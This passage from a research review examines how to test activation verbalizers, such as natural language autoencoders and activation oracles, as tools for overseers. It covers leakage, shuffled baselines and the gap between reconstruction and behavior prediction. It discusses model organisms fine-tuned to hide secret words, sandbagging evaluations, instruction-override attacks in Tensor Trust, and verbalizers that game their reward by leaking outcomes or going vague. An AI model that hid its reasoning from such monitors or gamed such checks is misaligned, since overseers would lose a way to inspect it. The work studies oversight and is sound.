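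**Predicting behavior on related inputs.** Counterfactual simulation makes an explanation that just states the model's answer less useful, but only if the edits often change the model's behavior. If the model also refuses nine in ten of the edited requests, "the model will refuse" is still 90% accurate.

Sia and colleagues generate the related input from the explanation. If the sentence is "The dog is barking at the girl" and the explanation is "The dog is an animal", the new sentence is "The animal is barking at the girl". If the explanation describes the subject model's reasoning, a model that judged the first sentence true should also judge the second true. Explanations written from the judgment alone scored lowest on this test, at −0.245, compared with 0.126 for the normal ones. But the method has to extract a simple logical relation from each explanation, and *RORA* objects that most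 written rationales are too complex for that. Several paragraphs from an NLA are surely too complex as well, so for activation explanations a person or a language model would have to write the edited requests.

**Masking the answer.** A researcher can delete "will refuse" from the explanation before the simulator reads it. This is easy but unreliable, because "preparing an apology" has much the same meaning. Even the form of a sentence can reveal the answer. Sia and colleagues note that explanations of the form "A is not a B" mostly accompany a judgment of contradiction, whatever A and B are. The researcher should therefore give the simulator the masked explanation without the request and measure how well it still predicts the outcome. The researcher shouldn't try to remove every clue, since that would remove the reasons too. Reporting the gain before and after masking is more useful, because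 a gain that disappears came from the stated outcome.

**Comparing with an empty explanation.** *REV* (2022) uses as a baseline a sentence that merely combines the input with the output, which *RORA* calls a vacuous rationale. For the padlock request, it might be "The user asks how to open a padlock, and the model will refuse". If the simulator has to predict that same refusal, no explanation can do better than this sentence, so the comparison shows only how well the simulator scores when it is told the answer. On edited requests where the behavior changes half of the time, the sentence should be nearly useless, and a real explanation should score higher.

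**Withholding explanations from the test cases.** Pruthi and colleagues gave their student networks no explanations of the cases they had to predict, which rules out this kind of leak. An "explanation" that listed all the subject model's weights would still have allowed perfect predictions, so the researchers limited explanations to forms that people can understand and used simulators built differently from the subject model. This design suits an auditor who wants to learn how a model generally behaves before its release, but not an overseer who will read an explanation of the specific case being judged.

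A verbalizer trained to help a simulator is likely to learn to leak, because stating the outcome is the easiest way to succeed. Hase and colleagues tried to prevent this by penalizing a model that writes explanations whenever the simulator could predict the output from the explanation alone. On the multiple-choice questions, this lowered the share of leaking explanations from 85.6% to 75.2%. The adjusted score rose from −1.3 to 3.1, a change that could be due to chance.

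### Leakage through the question

The question put to an activation oracle can also leak information. If a researcher asks "Why is the model about to refuse?" only in cases where it did refuse, the simulator can predict the refusal from the question alone. More subtly, "Is the model worried that the user is breaking in?" introduces the idea of a break-in whether or not the activation contains it. To prevent this, the researcher should ask the oracle the same question in every case and also show that question to the simulator in the round without explanations.

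An oracle may also be able to answer by reconstructing the nearby text from the activation and reasoning about it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a way to write questions that make this harder. A separate language model splits the subject model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that is hard to answer from the first part alone. Although developed for training, these questions would also suit a prediction test, because the second part of the reasoning shows what the subject model did next.

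The wording of a question can affect the oracle's accuracy even when it doesn't leak the answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports a check on 16 runs in which the oracle received activations from tokens where the subject model had already written its answer, so the oracle should have been able to report it. It was right in 2 runs when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and in 7 when asked "What is the model recommending?" about the same activations. A closed question that named the possible answers worked well enough to pass the check. The researchers suspect that the oracle's training contained many questions like the closed one and few like the first.

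Sixteen runs is a small sample. Even if all five differences between the two open questions went in the same direction, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided about one time in sixteen. But the researchers are right that a failure by the oracle means little until the same wording has succeeded in a case where the answer is known to be there. Naming the possible answers lets the oracle score by guessing, and with two options it will be right half of the time.

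An oracle answering a closed question can also favor whichever option comes last. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) corrects for this by asking an oracle twice whether the subject model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, with the two words in the opposite order the second time. Each result is the oracle's score for "evaluation" minus its score for "deployment". If the activation contributes $a$ to this difference and the last option gets a bonus of $b$, the two results are $a - b$ and $a + b$, and their average is $a$. Averaging doesn't remove a general preference for the word "evaluation", which would favor that answer in both orders. A researcher could measure that preference by asking the same questions about activations from unrelated conversations.

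Sometimes the subject model itself can't handle a question's wording. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained subject models on facts about invented people. The models answered questions such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?" correctly more than 80% of the time, but were right only about 55% of the time on questions such as "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?", where chance is about 50%. An oracle that does poorly on such facts may be reading activations that don't represent them reliably. It therefore helps to ask the subject model each question directly, where possible, before attributing a failure to the oracle.

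Denamganaï avoids leading questions by giving the oracle the same request every time, "Describe this text." This makes the comparison with NLAs fairer, since an NLA doesn't receive a question. But the oracle wasn't trained on that request or on activations from the layer that Denamganaï used, so the result covers only one generic use of an oracle and doesn't measure its best performance.

### Swapping in another case's explanation

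Any of these tests can contain clues that the researcher hasn't noticed. Denamganaï estimates their effect by running the test again with the wrong evidence. In the main experiment, a reader must rank a true account of a conversation above up to eight false ones, which another model made by editing the true account. The score is the AUC within each conversation, so random ranking gives 0.5. The edited accounts may resemble one another in ways that make the original stand out, which would let a reader find it without any evidence.

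To measure this, Denamganaï keeps the accounts and replaces the explanation with one from another conversation. The resulting score, $A_{\text{shuf}}$, is the shuffled-evidence floor. If $A$ is the score with the right explanation, then

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{A - A_{\text{shuf}}}{1 - A_{\text{shuf}}}$$

Mayne and colleagues use this formula, but their baseline has no explanation instead of the wrong one. A language model that read the NLA explanations of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.615, against a floor of 0.563. The explanations added 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, a normalized gain of 12%. Measured from 0.5 instead of the floor, the gain would have been 23%.

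The floor can change the picture in either direction, as these results for Qwen show:

| Reader and evidence | Score | Floor | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, transcript | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |
| Language model, NLA explanation | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% |
| Qwen's reconstructor, NLA explanation | 0.526 | 0.424 | 17.8% |
| Gemma's reconstructor, NLA explanation, true account reworded | 0.721 | 0.699 | 7.3% |

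The score of 0.721 is the highest of any reader without the transcript, but nearly all of it comes from the accounts themselves, because rewording the true account made it stand out from the others. The explanation did help the reader that scored 0.526, even though that score is close to chance, since the same reader scored below chance with the wrong explanation. The gain depended on wording and fell to 2.0% when Denamganaï reworded the true account. On the original accounts, the logit lens gave the language model a gain of at most 7%. The activation oracle, which Denamganaï could test only on Gemma, gave it 19%, compared with about 25% for Gemma's NLA explanations. The accounts were about what the conversation contained, so these figures don't measure how well the logit lens would predict a refusal.

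The same control works for predicting behavior. In the earlier example, explanations raised a simulator's correct predictions from 140 to 156 out of 200. Suppose the simulator gets 152 right if we pair each request with another request's explanation. Then 12 of the 16 extra correct predictions don't depend on what the explanation says about the particular request. Perhaps the explanations all mention possible harm, which leads a simulator that expected too few refusals to predict more. The other 4 correct predictions are a gain of 2 percentage points, or 8% after normalization.

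An unrelated substitute explanation may exaggerate the gain. For example, an explanation about soup attached to a request about a padlock may confuse the simulator and push the floor below its accuracy with no explanation. Swapping explanations between similar requests, such as two about locks, gives a stricter test. Researchers should report the accuracy without explanations next to the floor, so that readers can see whether the wrong explanations reduced accuracy. They should also be careful when the floor is close to 1, because normalizing then magnifies both small improvements and random variation. With a floor of 0.95, an improvement of one percentage point becomes a normalized gain of 20%.

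The floor does not correct for label leakage. The explanation "The model will refuse" helps a reader predict the case it was written for and fails when attached to a request that the model answers, so a verbalizer that only stated outcomes would get an excellent normalized gain. The floor also does not remove shortcuts that work only when the evidence belongs to the case. In Denamganaï's hint experiment, for example, a reader who knew the correct answers could often guess whether a hint had changed the model's answer. Shuffling would not reveal this shortcut because it also removes the question.

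## Checking whether the explanation adds to the transcript

An explanation can pass all of these checks and still be useless to an overseer, because it may only repeat the transcript. For example, an overseer who has read the request learns nothing from the explanation "a request to open a neighbor's padlock without the key", even though it doesn't leak the model's reply and would score above the shuffled-evidence floor because it belongs to the right case.

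Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran into a version of this problem in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They had a language model judge whether NLA explanations were about an attack on the subject model. In one dataset, Tensor Trust, the prompt tells the model to protect an access code, and attackers try to override its instructions. The judge classified the explanations as being about an attack at 68% to 86% of token positions, but less often inside the attack than outside it. Even when nobody was attacking, the judge counted explanations that reflected the instruction to protect the code as being about the threat.

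### Questions that don't require the activation

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the usual tests of verbalizers require an activation. The paper calls information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. One common test asks for simple facts, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the input. The paper compares two verbalization methods with a baseline in which the same language model reads the input text and the question, without activations.

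Patchscopes inserts one activation into a model not trained as a verbalizer. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), the trained verbalizer from the work on LatentQA, reads the activations at every token of the input. The table gives the average accuracy over six kinds of fact. In each column, the same model served as the subject model and as the starting point for the verbalizer.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
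|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Input text only | 64% | 68% |

LIT beat the baseline on some kinds of fact and lost on others. With Llama, for example, it named an athlete's sport correctly 84% of the time, compared with 76% for the baseline, but it named a food's country correctly only 45% of the time, against 58%. Overall, the activations gave LIT no advantage. The verbalizer is a language model and already knows a country's currency, so a good score on this test may show only that the activations still contain the country's name.

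To see whether that could account for the scores, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from the activations, then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama. With activations from every token, this also averaged 64%. With a single activation, the rebuilt text was less accurate, and the best version averaged about 31%. Patchscopes scored higher, but it inserted the activation at each layer of the verbalizer in turn and counted as correct if any output contained the answer. With only one layer, it averaged about 10%.

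These results show that a verbalizer could get the same score by rebuilding the text, though they don't prove that verbalizers work this way. The test therefore can't distinguish a verbalizer that reveals the subject model's knowledge from one that doesn't.

### Where a correct answer comes from

A correct answer has three possible sources. The subject model may have recalled or worked out the answer, so the activation carries it. The activation may carry only the input text. Or the verbalizer may supply the answer from its own knowledge, like the oracle that infers that a user is Irish when the subject model has not. The last two often work together, because the verbalizer needs to know what the text is about before it can add anything. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) argues that verbalizers that answer questions are especially hard to test because they combine reading the activation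 with answering the question.

Li and colleagues separated these sources by training the subject model on facts that the verbalizer hadn't been trained on. They invented people, gave each a country, a favorite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned the subject model on their biographies. They made three versions of the dataset. In the first, the attributes fit what someone might guess from the person's name. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes between people. In the third, they invented the attributes as well, so that general knowledge wouldn't help.

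| Country of an invented person (Llama) | Plausible | Shuffled | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | 72% | 3% | 0% |
| Name and question only | 36% | 2% | 0% |

LIT was twice as accurate as the baseline on the first version, but it failed when the answers could no longer be guessed from the name. On the invented attributes, both LIT and Patchscopes scored zero in all six categories. On the shuffled dataset, the answers matched the original attributes more often than the ones the subject model had learned. The verbalizer was apparently guessing from the name instead of using what the subject model had learned.

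The researchers also tried the reverse, fine-tuning the verbalizer, but not the subject model, on biographies of the invented people. A verbalizer that reported only the subject model's knowledge should have scored about zero. LIT gave the answer from the biographies 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of this could be guessing, because a verbalizer trained on these biographies may have learned only a few possible answers.

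The zeros don't apply to every verbalizer. Both subject models were small, and their activations may not have held the facts in an accessible form. In a larger version of the dataset, with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a probe was right only 18% to 38% of the time. *Activation Oracles* reports that verbalizers with more varied training can recover biographical facts that fine-tuning has put into a model, even without training on a fine-tuned model's activations. In 21% of cases, its oracle also named a secret word that wasn't in the prompt, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals.

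Torrielli and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence that an explanation can contain information that isn't in the text. They took copies of four open models, each fine-tuned to hint at one of three secret words ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it, and read the copies' activations with the NLA verbalizers that Anthropic's researchers had trained on the original models. All three copies of a model received the same prompts, which contained none of the three words, and were read with the same verbalizer. The explanations named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of token positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Only the copies' different weights can explain this difference. A tendency that nobody deliberately trained could be harder to find, though, because training a model to hint at one word may make that word unusually prominent in its activations.

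A tester can't easily avoid the third source by choosing an unrelated model as the verbalizer. When Ministral read Llama's activations in the currency test, LIT's accuracy was between 0% and 20%, depending on the kind of fact. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* gets much better results across model families with its trained adapter, and its experiments suggest that the adapter recovers the facts specific to each input. But a copy of the subject model may have an advantage. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained several models to describe Llama-3.1-8B's internal features, which are directions among its activations, and then tested them on whole activations. It scored each description by how well it predicted where in a text the activation's direction would be active, with 100 as a perfect correlation. Llama-3.1-8B scored 50 when describing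 itself, Qwen3-8B scored 21, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 34 at best.

The best verbalizer may therefore be the one whose own knowledge is hardest to tell apart from the subject model's. Denamganaï acknowledges that his tests don't separate the two. A tester can separate them by changing the subject model's weights while keeping the verbalizer and the text fixed, as Torrielli and colleagues did.

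### What the transcript settles

Denamganaï sets out when an explanation could contain something that the transcript doesn't. Let $Y$ be whether some claim is true, $T$ the transcript, $h$ the activation and $Z$ the explanation. The mutual information $I(Y;T)$ measures how much reading the transcript reduces uncertainty about the claim, in bits. Take a claim that the transcript settles, such as "the user says the neighbor is away":

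1. Anyone who has read the transcript knows whether the claim is true, so no uncertainty is left.
2. The model computes the activation from the transcript and its weights. The weights don't depend on what this user wrote, so the activation can carry information about the claim only by way of the transcript.
3. The verbalizer reads only the activation, so the explanation can't carry more information about the claim than the activation does.

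Together, these steps give

$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;h) \le I(Y;T) = H(Y)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty before reading anything. It also follows that $I(Y;Z \mid T) = 0$, which means that the explanation adds nothing for someone who already has the transcript. This is close to obvious, since nothing can reduce an uncertainty that is already zero. Its use is in sorting claims: if the transcript settles every claim in a test, the test can't show that a verbalizer gives an overseer new information, however well it scores.

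The limit disappears when a claim depends on the model's weights. Suppose an overseer has one of Torrielli and colleagues' three copies of a model and doesn't know which. If all three are equally likely, the uncertainty about the secret word is $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits. The prompt is the same for all three, so reading it gives 0 bits, and the overseer has at best a one-in-three chance of guessing the word. The activation depends on the weights as well as the prompt, so it could provide up to 1.58 bits.

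Denamganaï points out that someone who knew the weights could compute every activation from the transcript, and so would learn nothing new from the activations. Activations add to the transcript only for an overseer who doesn't know the weights. In practice that is every overseer, because a person who has the file of billions of weights still doesn't know what the model will do.

Whether a model refuses a request depends on its weights as well as the request, so an explanation could in principle predict refusals better than the baseline of using the transcript alone. But there may be little room for improvement if a simulator can already predict most refusals from the request. Anyone who can run the model can also see its next reply directly. Explanations are more useful for predicting behavior that is slow, expensive or dangerous to observe.

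### Picking out the true account

Denamganaï's lineup experiment, which used true and edited accounts of a conversation, shows how much of what can be learned from the transcript can also be learned from an explanation. It used 96 conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B, all from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of four things: the topic, the kind of exchange, what the user did and what the assistant did. Each false version changed one or two claims. In one true account, the user created a "reality-shifting adventure", and a false version changed this to a "time-traveling adventure".

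A language model from a different family read evidence about the conversation and chose the account that the evidence supported. In an easier version, the wrong options were true accounts of other conversations, so the model only had to identify the right conversation. The table shows scores on a scale where 0% is the score with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect score.

| What the reader saw | Identifying the conversation | Rejecting altered accounts |
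|---|---|---|
| Transcript (Qwen's conversations) | 95% | 99.7% |
| NLA explanation, Gemma | 77% | 26% |
| NLA explanation, Qwen | 73% | 12% |
| Activation oracle, Gemma, same layer as the NLA | 60% | 19% |
| Activation oracle, Gemma, its default layer | 47% | 8% |
| Logit lens, Gemma | 21% | 7% |
| Logit lens, Qwen | 6% | 2% |

A reader of the NLA explanations could usually tell which conversation they described, but often couldn't tell a true account of it from one with a changed detail. The results were nearly the same when Denamganaï reworded the true accounts: 12.5% for Qwen's explanations, about 25% for Gemma's and 92% for the transcript. The transcript scored so high partly because Denamganaï kept a false account only if a model that had read the transcript preferred the true one. Still, the differences were not hard to find, since a small model that only judges whether one text implies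 another closed 63% of the distance when it read the transcript.

The oracle may be able to do better than it did here, since it received only the request "Describe this text" and was not given the accounts. Asking it a question about each account, such as whether the user is writing about time travel, would be closer to what it was trained for. The unfamiliar layer doesn't seem to have hurt its performance, since it did worse at its default layer. The logit lens was also at a disadvantage, because the reader got a raw list of 30 tokens from one layer. Denamganaï notes that such lists become much more competitive when a language model first summarizes tokens from many layers.

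The oracle and the NLA also produced quite different text from the same activation. The NLA's explanation did not support 71% of the oracle's concepts, and the oracle's answer did not support 84% of the NLA's. In the first conversations Denamganaï inspected, the oracle described the content of the conversation, while the NLA described the format and plan of the reply. An explanation of the reply's format and plan would do badly in these lineups even if it were useful for predicting behavior.

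The transcript is enough to check every account in the lineups, so no explanation could have beaten it. Denamganaï argues that claims which can be checked against the transcript are the easy case, and that an NLA's failure on them leaves no reason to expect success on claims that nobody can check. This is a fair reason not to trust the details, but a weaker reason to expect failure on harder claims. A model at the end of its reply has little need to keep track of what kind of adventure it was writing about, but it may still represent a plan. A probe trained to recover the conversation's general content from the same activation closed only 17% of the distance, so many of the details may have been missing from the activation or hard to extract. However, the explanations did no better in Denamganaï's hint experiment, which tested a claim about the model's own processing.

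One would expect a summary to score this high on identification. Denamganaï cites an analysis in which Audrey Anurin concluded that much of the NLAs' reconstruction quality comes from "common-sense summaries of the preceding prompt".

### When a summary is enough

One reply is that overseers have limited time. A 500-page transcript may settle whether an agent deleted a file, but a person with ten minutes could easily miss the line that shows it. The inequalities above mean that an explanation can't contain more about a fact than the transcript does, but they don't limit how easy the explanation is to use. Denamganaï accepts that an explanation could make a fact easier to use for a reader with limited computing power.

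This is a benefit if the explanations are short, but they often aren't. According to Torrielli and colleagues, the released NLA verbalizers write about 130 tokens per activation, so explaining every position of a 1,000-token transcript would produce about 130,000 tokens. They also found that on three of their four datasets, explaining a well-chosen 5% of positions kept about 96% of the success rate, where success meant getting at least one explanation about the threat. That would still produce 6,500 tokens, more than six times the length of the transcript. Another model could read all the explanations and pass on the few that matter, but it could also read the transcript instead.

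A tester who wants to show that explanations save effort should compare them with a summary of the same length, written by a language model that has read the transcript. The summary would probably contain fewer false claims, given how many of the NLAs' claims the transcript doesn't support. If the simulator does as well with the summary, the verbalizer isn't needed for this purpose.

### Transcript, explanation and both

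The basic comparison has three conditions: the simulator predicts the same cases from the transcript alone, from the explanation alone and from both together. Suppose a model refuses 110 of 200 requests, so a simulator that always predicts a refusal is right 55% of the time. The other results might look like this:

| What the simulator reads | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation alone | 140 of 200 | 70% |
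| Transcript alone | 150 of 200 | 75% |
| Both | 152 of 200 | 76% |

The explanation alone scores 15 points higher than always predicting a refusal, but it adds only 1 point for an overseer who already has the transcript, and with 200 cases that could easily be chance. The difference between the last two rows is the one to report for such an overseer. If it is negative, the explanations are misleading the simulator, perhaps because it gives more weight to their false details than to the transcript. The result for the explanation alone helps interpret a small difference. If the explanation does well alone but adds nothing to the transcript, it probably repeats the transcript. If it also does badly alone, it may contain little that is relevant to the behavior, or the simulator may be unable to use it.

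Denamganaï describes a study by Parrack and colleagues that made the same kind of comparison with probes, measuring how much a deception monitor improved when it also received a probe's scores. The improvement was weak, and the monitor did worse with the scores on the one dataset where the visible text was already enough to tell whether the model was being truthful.

If the transcript and explanation together clearly yield better predictions than the transcript alone, the tester still has to find out why. To measure how much of the gain comes from picking out the important points, the tester can replace the explanation with an ordinary summary alongside the transcript. To measure how much comes from the text and the verbalizer's own knowledge, the tester can run a differently fine-tuned copy of the subject model on the same transcripts and use the same verbalizer to explain the copy's activations.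 The copy has to behave differently from the original on these cases, because otherwise accurate explanations of the copy would predict the original just as well. Any gain that neither substitute reproduces is good evidence that the explanation reveals something about the subject model.

Some cases make that kind of gain easier to detect. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suggest using inputs to which the subject model and the verbalizer respond differently, so that the verbalizer can't succeed by giving its own answer. Denamganaï suggests creating two internal states with the same transcript, for example by adding a direction to the activations that gives the model a different persona. If both states are equally common, a simulator with only the transcript will be right half of the time, and it would need information from the activation to do better. The tester would have to confirm separately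 that the change altered the model's behavior and that the altered activations were not too unlike those the verbalizer was trained on. The comparison should also include ordinary cases, because cases chosen to make the transcript useless can't show how often an overseer would need more than the transcript.

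## Whether better reconstruction brings better prediction

Denamganaï's proof shows that a good reconstruction score can't guarantee good predictions, but it doesn't settle whether the two improve together in the NLAs people train. Anthropic reports that explanations become more informative as reconstruction improves. If this held throughout training, a researcher could choose between two versions of an NLA by FVE alone, which takes no extra work to measure. The evidence supports doing so early in training, but much less later.

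### Five evaluations of three Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five evaluations from settings where they could tell in advance what an activation should contain, then checked whether the explanations mentioned it. They test, for example, whether explanations mention traits of the user that the conversation implies, such as gender or occupation. Safety Sandbagging is about whether ethical concern led the model to answer as it did. In another evaluation, the model is given about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marks either the right answer every time or a wrong answer every time, and the explanation should reveal which.

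The researchers trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the same data, each at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Scores improved as FVE rose for all three models, but some gains were small. On an evaluation called Classification, the Opus NLA went from 83% to 86%. It was already right most of the time after the warm start on Claude's summaries, before reconstruction training began.

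As with the correlations between FVE and confabulation, these curves can't show that better reconstruction caused the change. Comparing NLAs with similar FVE but different explanations is more informative, and two such comparisons suggest that FVE misses a lot about the quality of explanations. The NLA that started from false statements finished with an FVE only 0.02 below that of the normal one, but its explanations made far fewer plausible claims. In informal experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed how the verbalizer's reward depends on the reconstruction error, by removing a logarithm. The explanations were much better written and more coherent at the same FVE, although training was slower and some evaluation scores fell slightly.

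The relationship is even less consistent across the three models. The Opus NLA had the lowest FVE throughout training but did best on four of the five evaluations, so choosing an NLA by its FVE would have given the wrong one for those four. The researchers don't give a cause, and they caution that differences between the models make the comparison hard to interpret. They also chose each NLA's settings and training budget separately. Opus may represent more about the user and the task, which would make its activations harder to compress into a few paragraphs but leave more for the explanations to mention. It may also write clearer explanations.

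Lek and colleagues also found that explanations in open models contained more relevant information as reconstruction improved. For the four released NLAs, a reader of the explanations classified texts correctly 79% to 86% of the time and picked the right continuation 97% to 99% of the time, although more than three-quarters of the assessed claims were unsupported or false. Readers can evidently get the gist from explanations whose details are mostly wrong. The continuation scores are so close to 100% that the test has little room to show whether one NLA is better than another.

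Most of these evaluations also measure something easier than predicting behavior. Bazzani and Mossing point out in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that the correct answer in the test with black squares is a fact about the text. The test doesn't measure whether the squares changed what the model did.

### What longer training did to a smaller model

Bazzani and Mossing designed evaluations closer to an auditor's work and tracked the results over 500 rounds of reconstruction training. They trained twelve NLAs for Qwen3-8B, three with each of four recipes. Results on every evaluation improved sharply in the first 100 rounds. The table shows how results on six of them changed afterward.

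| What the explanation should reveal | After round 100 |
|---|---|
| The secret word a model organism is hiding | Improved for most of training |
| A concept that researchers added to the activations | Improved for most of training |
| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Stayed flat |
| The age group of a blog post's author | Stayed flat |
| A technique for solving a mathematics problem | Declined |
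| The period in which a passage of prose was written | Declined |

The last two scores fell while the reconstruction reward was still rising. Choosing the version with the highest FVE would therefore have given worse results on both scores than choosing an earlier one.

In the mathematics test, Qwen had to answer without writing out any working. The researchers sampled five explanations of the activation just before the answer, and a judge looked in them for a technique that could plausibly have produced the answer, such as Vieta's formula. Finding one doesn't establish that Qwen used it. The correct answers are more certain in the test on historical periods, because the researchers knew when each passage was written. A judge read explanations of four activations from each passage and assigned the passage to one of three periods between 1700 and 1920.

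In the tests on periods and authors, the explanations were also more useful than the transcript, which is rare. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen itself about the author's age, native language or period, using 32 wordings. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read the explanations than when it read the text. But the explanations may only help a weak reader, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone.

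The researchers suggest three reasons why a score might stop improving:

- The activation may not contain the information. They suspect this for the hints and for authors' ages, where neither longer training nor better recipes helped.
- The activation may contain it, but mentioning it may not improve the reconstruction enough. They suggest this for mathematics and historical periods.
- Mentioning it may improve the reconstruction, but the verbalizer may not have learned to do so yet. This fits the secret words and added concepts, where scores were still rising.

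Missing information can't easily explain why two of the scores fell, because the same activations had supported better explanations at round 100. The second reason is therefore the most plausible, and the definition of FVE shows how it could happen.

### How much a refusal weighs

One can split an activation into perpendicular directions and ask how well the reconstructor recovers each of them. Let $v_j$ be the variance of the activations along direction $j$, and let $F_j$ be the fraction of that variance that the reconstruction explains. Then

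$$\text{FVE} = \frac{\sum_j v_j F_j}{\sum_j v_j}$$

Fraction of variance explained (FVE) weights each direction by how much activations vary along it, regardless of how the model uses that direction. Suppose the difference between a coming refusal and a coming answer lies along one direction with 0.5% of the total variance. A sentence that perfectly reveals the refusal, and helps with nothing else, can add at most 0.005 to FVE, so an explanation that got everything else right but never mentioned the refusal could still score 0.995. Yet the model's later layers might amplify that small difference until it determines the whole reply.

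Explanations are also limited in length. Bazzani and Mossing's verbalizers could write at most 150 tokens, so if a quotation from the last line of the text improves the reconstruction more than a sentence about the refusal does, training will favor the quotation.

The reconstruction and prediction scores should agree when the information that predicts the behavior also accounts for much of the activation's variance, as the topic or language of a text may. They should also agree early in training, when explanations are so poor that almost any accurate description improves both. They can diverge once adding one description means leaving out another, or when the predictive information has little effect on the activation that the NLA has to reconstruct.

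Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text and no explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64, even though an overseer who already has the transcript would learn nothing from those tokens. The researchers ran this check because one of their NLAs, which reads activations from 12 neighboring tokens, had begun to copy the text. Its explanations repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. Its FVE was about 0.8, so it conveyed more than the copied words, and its evaluation scores hadn't dropped much.

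The same arithmetic applies when someone reuses an NLA after the subject model has been trained further. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs lose little FVE when applied to lightly fine-tuned versions of the model they were trained on. This doesn't show that the explanations mention what the fine-tuning changed, because if the change accounts for 1% of the variance, an explanation can omit it with almost no loss of FVE. The paper also tries giving the verbalizer the difference between two activations. Subtraction removes what the two models share, so the change makes up much more of what the text has to describe.

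### Giving the verbalizer more to read

Bazzani and Mossing also tried to improve the NLAs. An ordinary NLA reads one layer at one token, and the relevant information may be elsewhere. For six of the models with secret words, the explanations revealed the word more reliably when the verbalizer received an activation from an earlier layer than the one it was trained on.

Their multilayer NLA therefore reads activations from 28 layers, though its reconstructor rebuilds only the activation at layer 24. The multilayer NLA found those six secret words more often than the ordinary NLA did, and it did about as well or better on the other evaluations. Making the reconstructor rebuild five layers instead of one brought no clear benefit.

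A second change adds a weighted average of the activations at earlier tokens, with weights the NLA learns. This improved the results on historical periods and left the others roughly the same. Both changes give the verbalizer more information, but the reconstruction target is still layer 24. The verbalizer may therefore leave out information from another layer or token if it doesn't help reconstruct that layer.

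The third change adds a reward for accuracy. For the last 50 rounds, a Claude model scored each explanation's accuracy from 1 to 9, and this score contributed about half of the variation in the total reward. It checked claims about the text against the text, and claims about what would come next against four sampled continuations, so the added reward partly measures prediction. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The only notable drawback was that explanations mentioned artificially added concepts less often.

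When the researchers used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by being vague. One text announced a Korean-language event and mentioned Cornell. The ordinary NLA attributed it to a student organization at Berkeley and also mentioned Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the extra reward called it an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is accurate but would fit many other texts. The judge already had instructions to give vague statements almost no credit, so instructions alone may not prevent vagueness.

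An NLA that combined these three changes beat the ordinary one on most evaluations, but it did no better at inferring authors' ages or determining whether a hint had caused an error. The hint test most directly measures how the model would have behaved under different conditions, so it is discouraging that neither more reconstruction training nor more input helped. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several activation-based methods, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior.

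Cost is a separate problem. The Claude verbalizers write about 500 tokens per activation, which makes it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried explaining the average activation over a window of $w$ tokens:

$$\bar{h}^{(w)}(t) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1}\frac{h(t-i)}{\lVert h(t-i)\rVert}$$

Averaging activations over a window of $w$ tokens shrinks information present at only one token to a $1/w$ share, preserves information present at every token, and partly cancels out unrelated details. Secret words, which explanations mentioned mostly at the start of the reply, became harder to find as the window grew. Signs of a fabricated answer became easier to find until the window extended beyond the fabrication. Training an NLA on windows of different sizes made it better at recovering secret words from wide ones. No width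 was best for finding both secret words and fabrications, so a tester who uses averages should choose the window to suit the behavior being tested.

### Oracles that start out as NLAs

Reconstruction training might also teach a verbalizer a general skill at reading activations, even if its explanations don't always show it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by turning Opus 4.6 verbalizers from four points in NLA training into activation oracles. They trained each verbalizer on the questions and answers from LatentQA, then ran versions of their evaluations in which they could ask it about the property directly.

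All of these oracles beat one that started from an ordinary copy of Opus, but more reconstruction training didn't reliably make them better. The verbalizer that had only been through the warm start sometimes produced a better oracle than verbalizers with reconstruction training. Oracles first trained to reproduce the 1 to 50 tokens before an activation were often about as good, and that training is simpler and takes less compute. After two or three million examples of it, however, the oracles tried to reproduce the text in the hint evaluation instead of answering the question.

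Simply rewording a question moved scores by up to 10% in either direction, so differences between these oracles should be interpreted cautiously. The question-and-answer training was also brief and used one narrow dataset, which could have hidden some of what the verbalizers had learned. Still, these results give no reason to keep training an NLA for a higher FVE if the goal is a good oracle.

### Training on prediction instead

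With the Predictive Concept Decoder, Huang and colleagues aimed to train an assistant to predict what a model does. They used reconstruction only for comparison.

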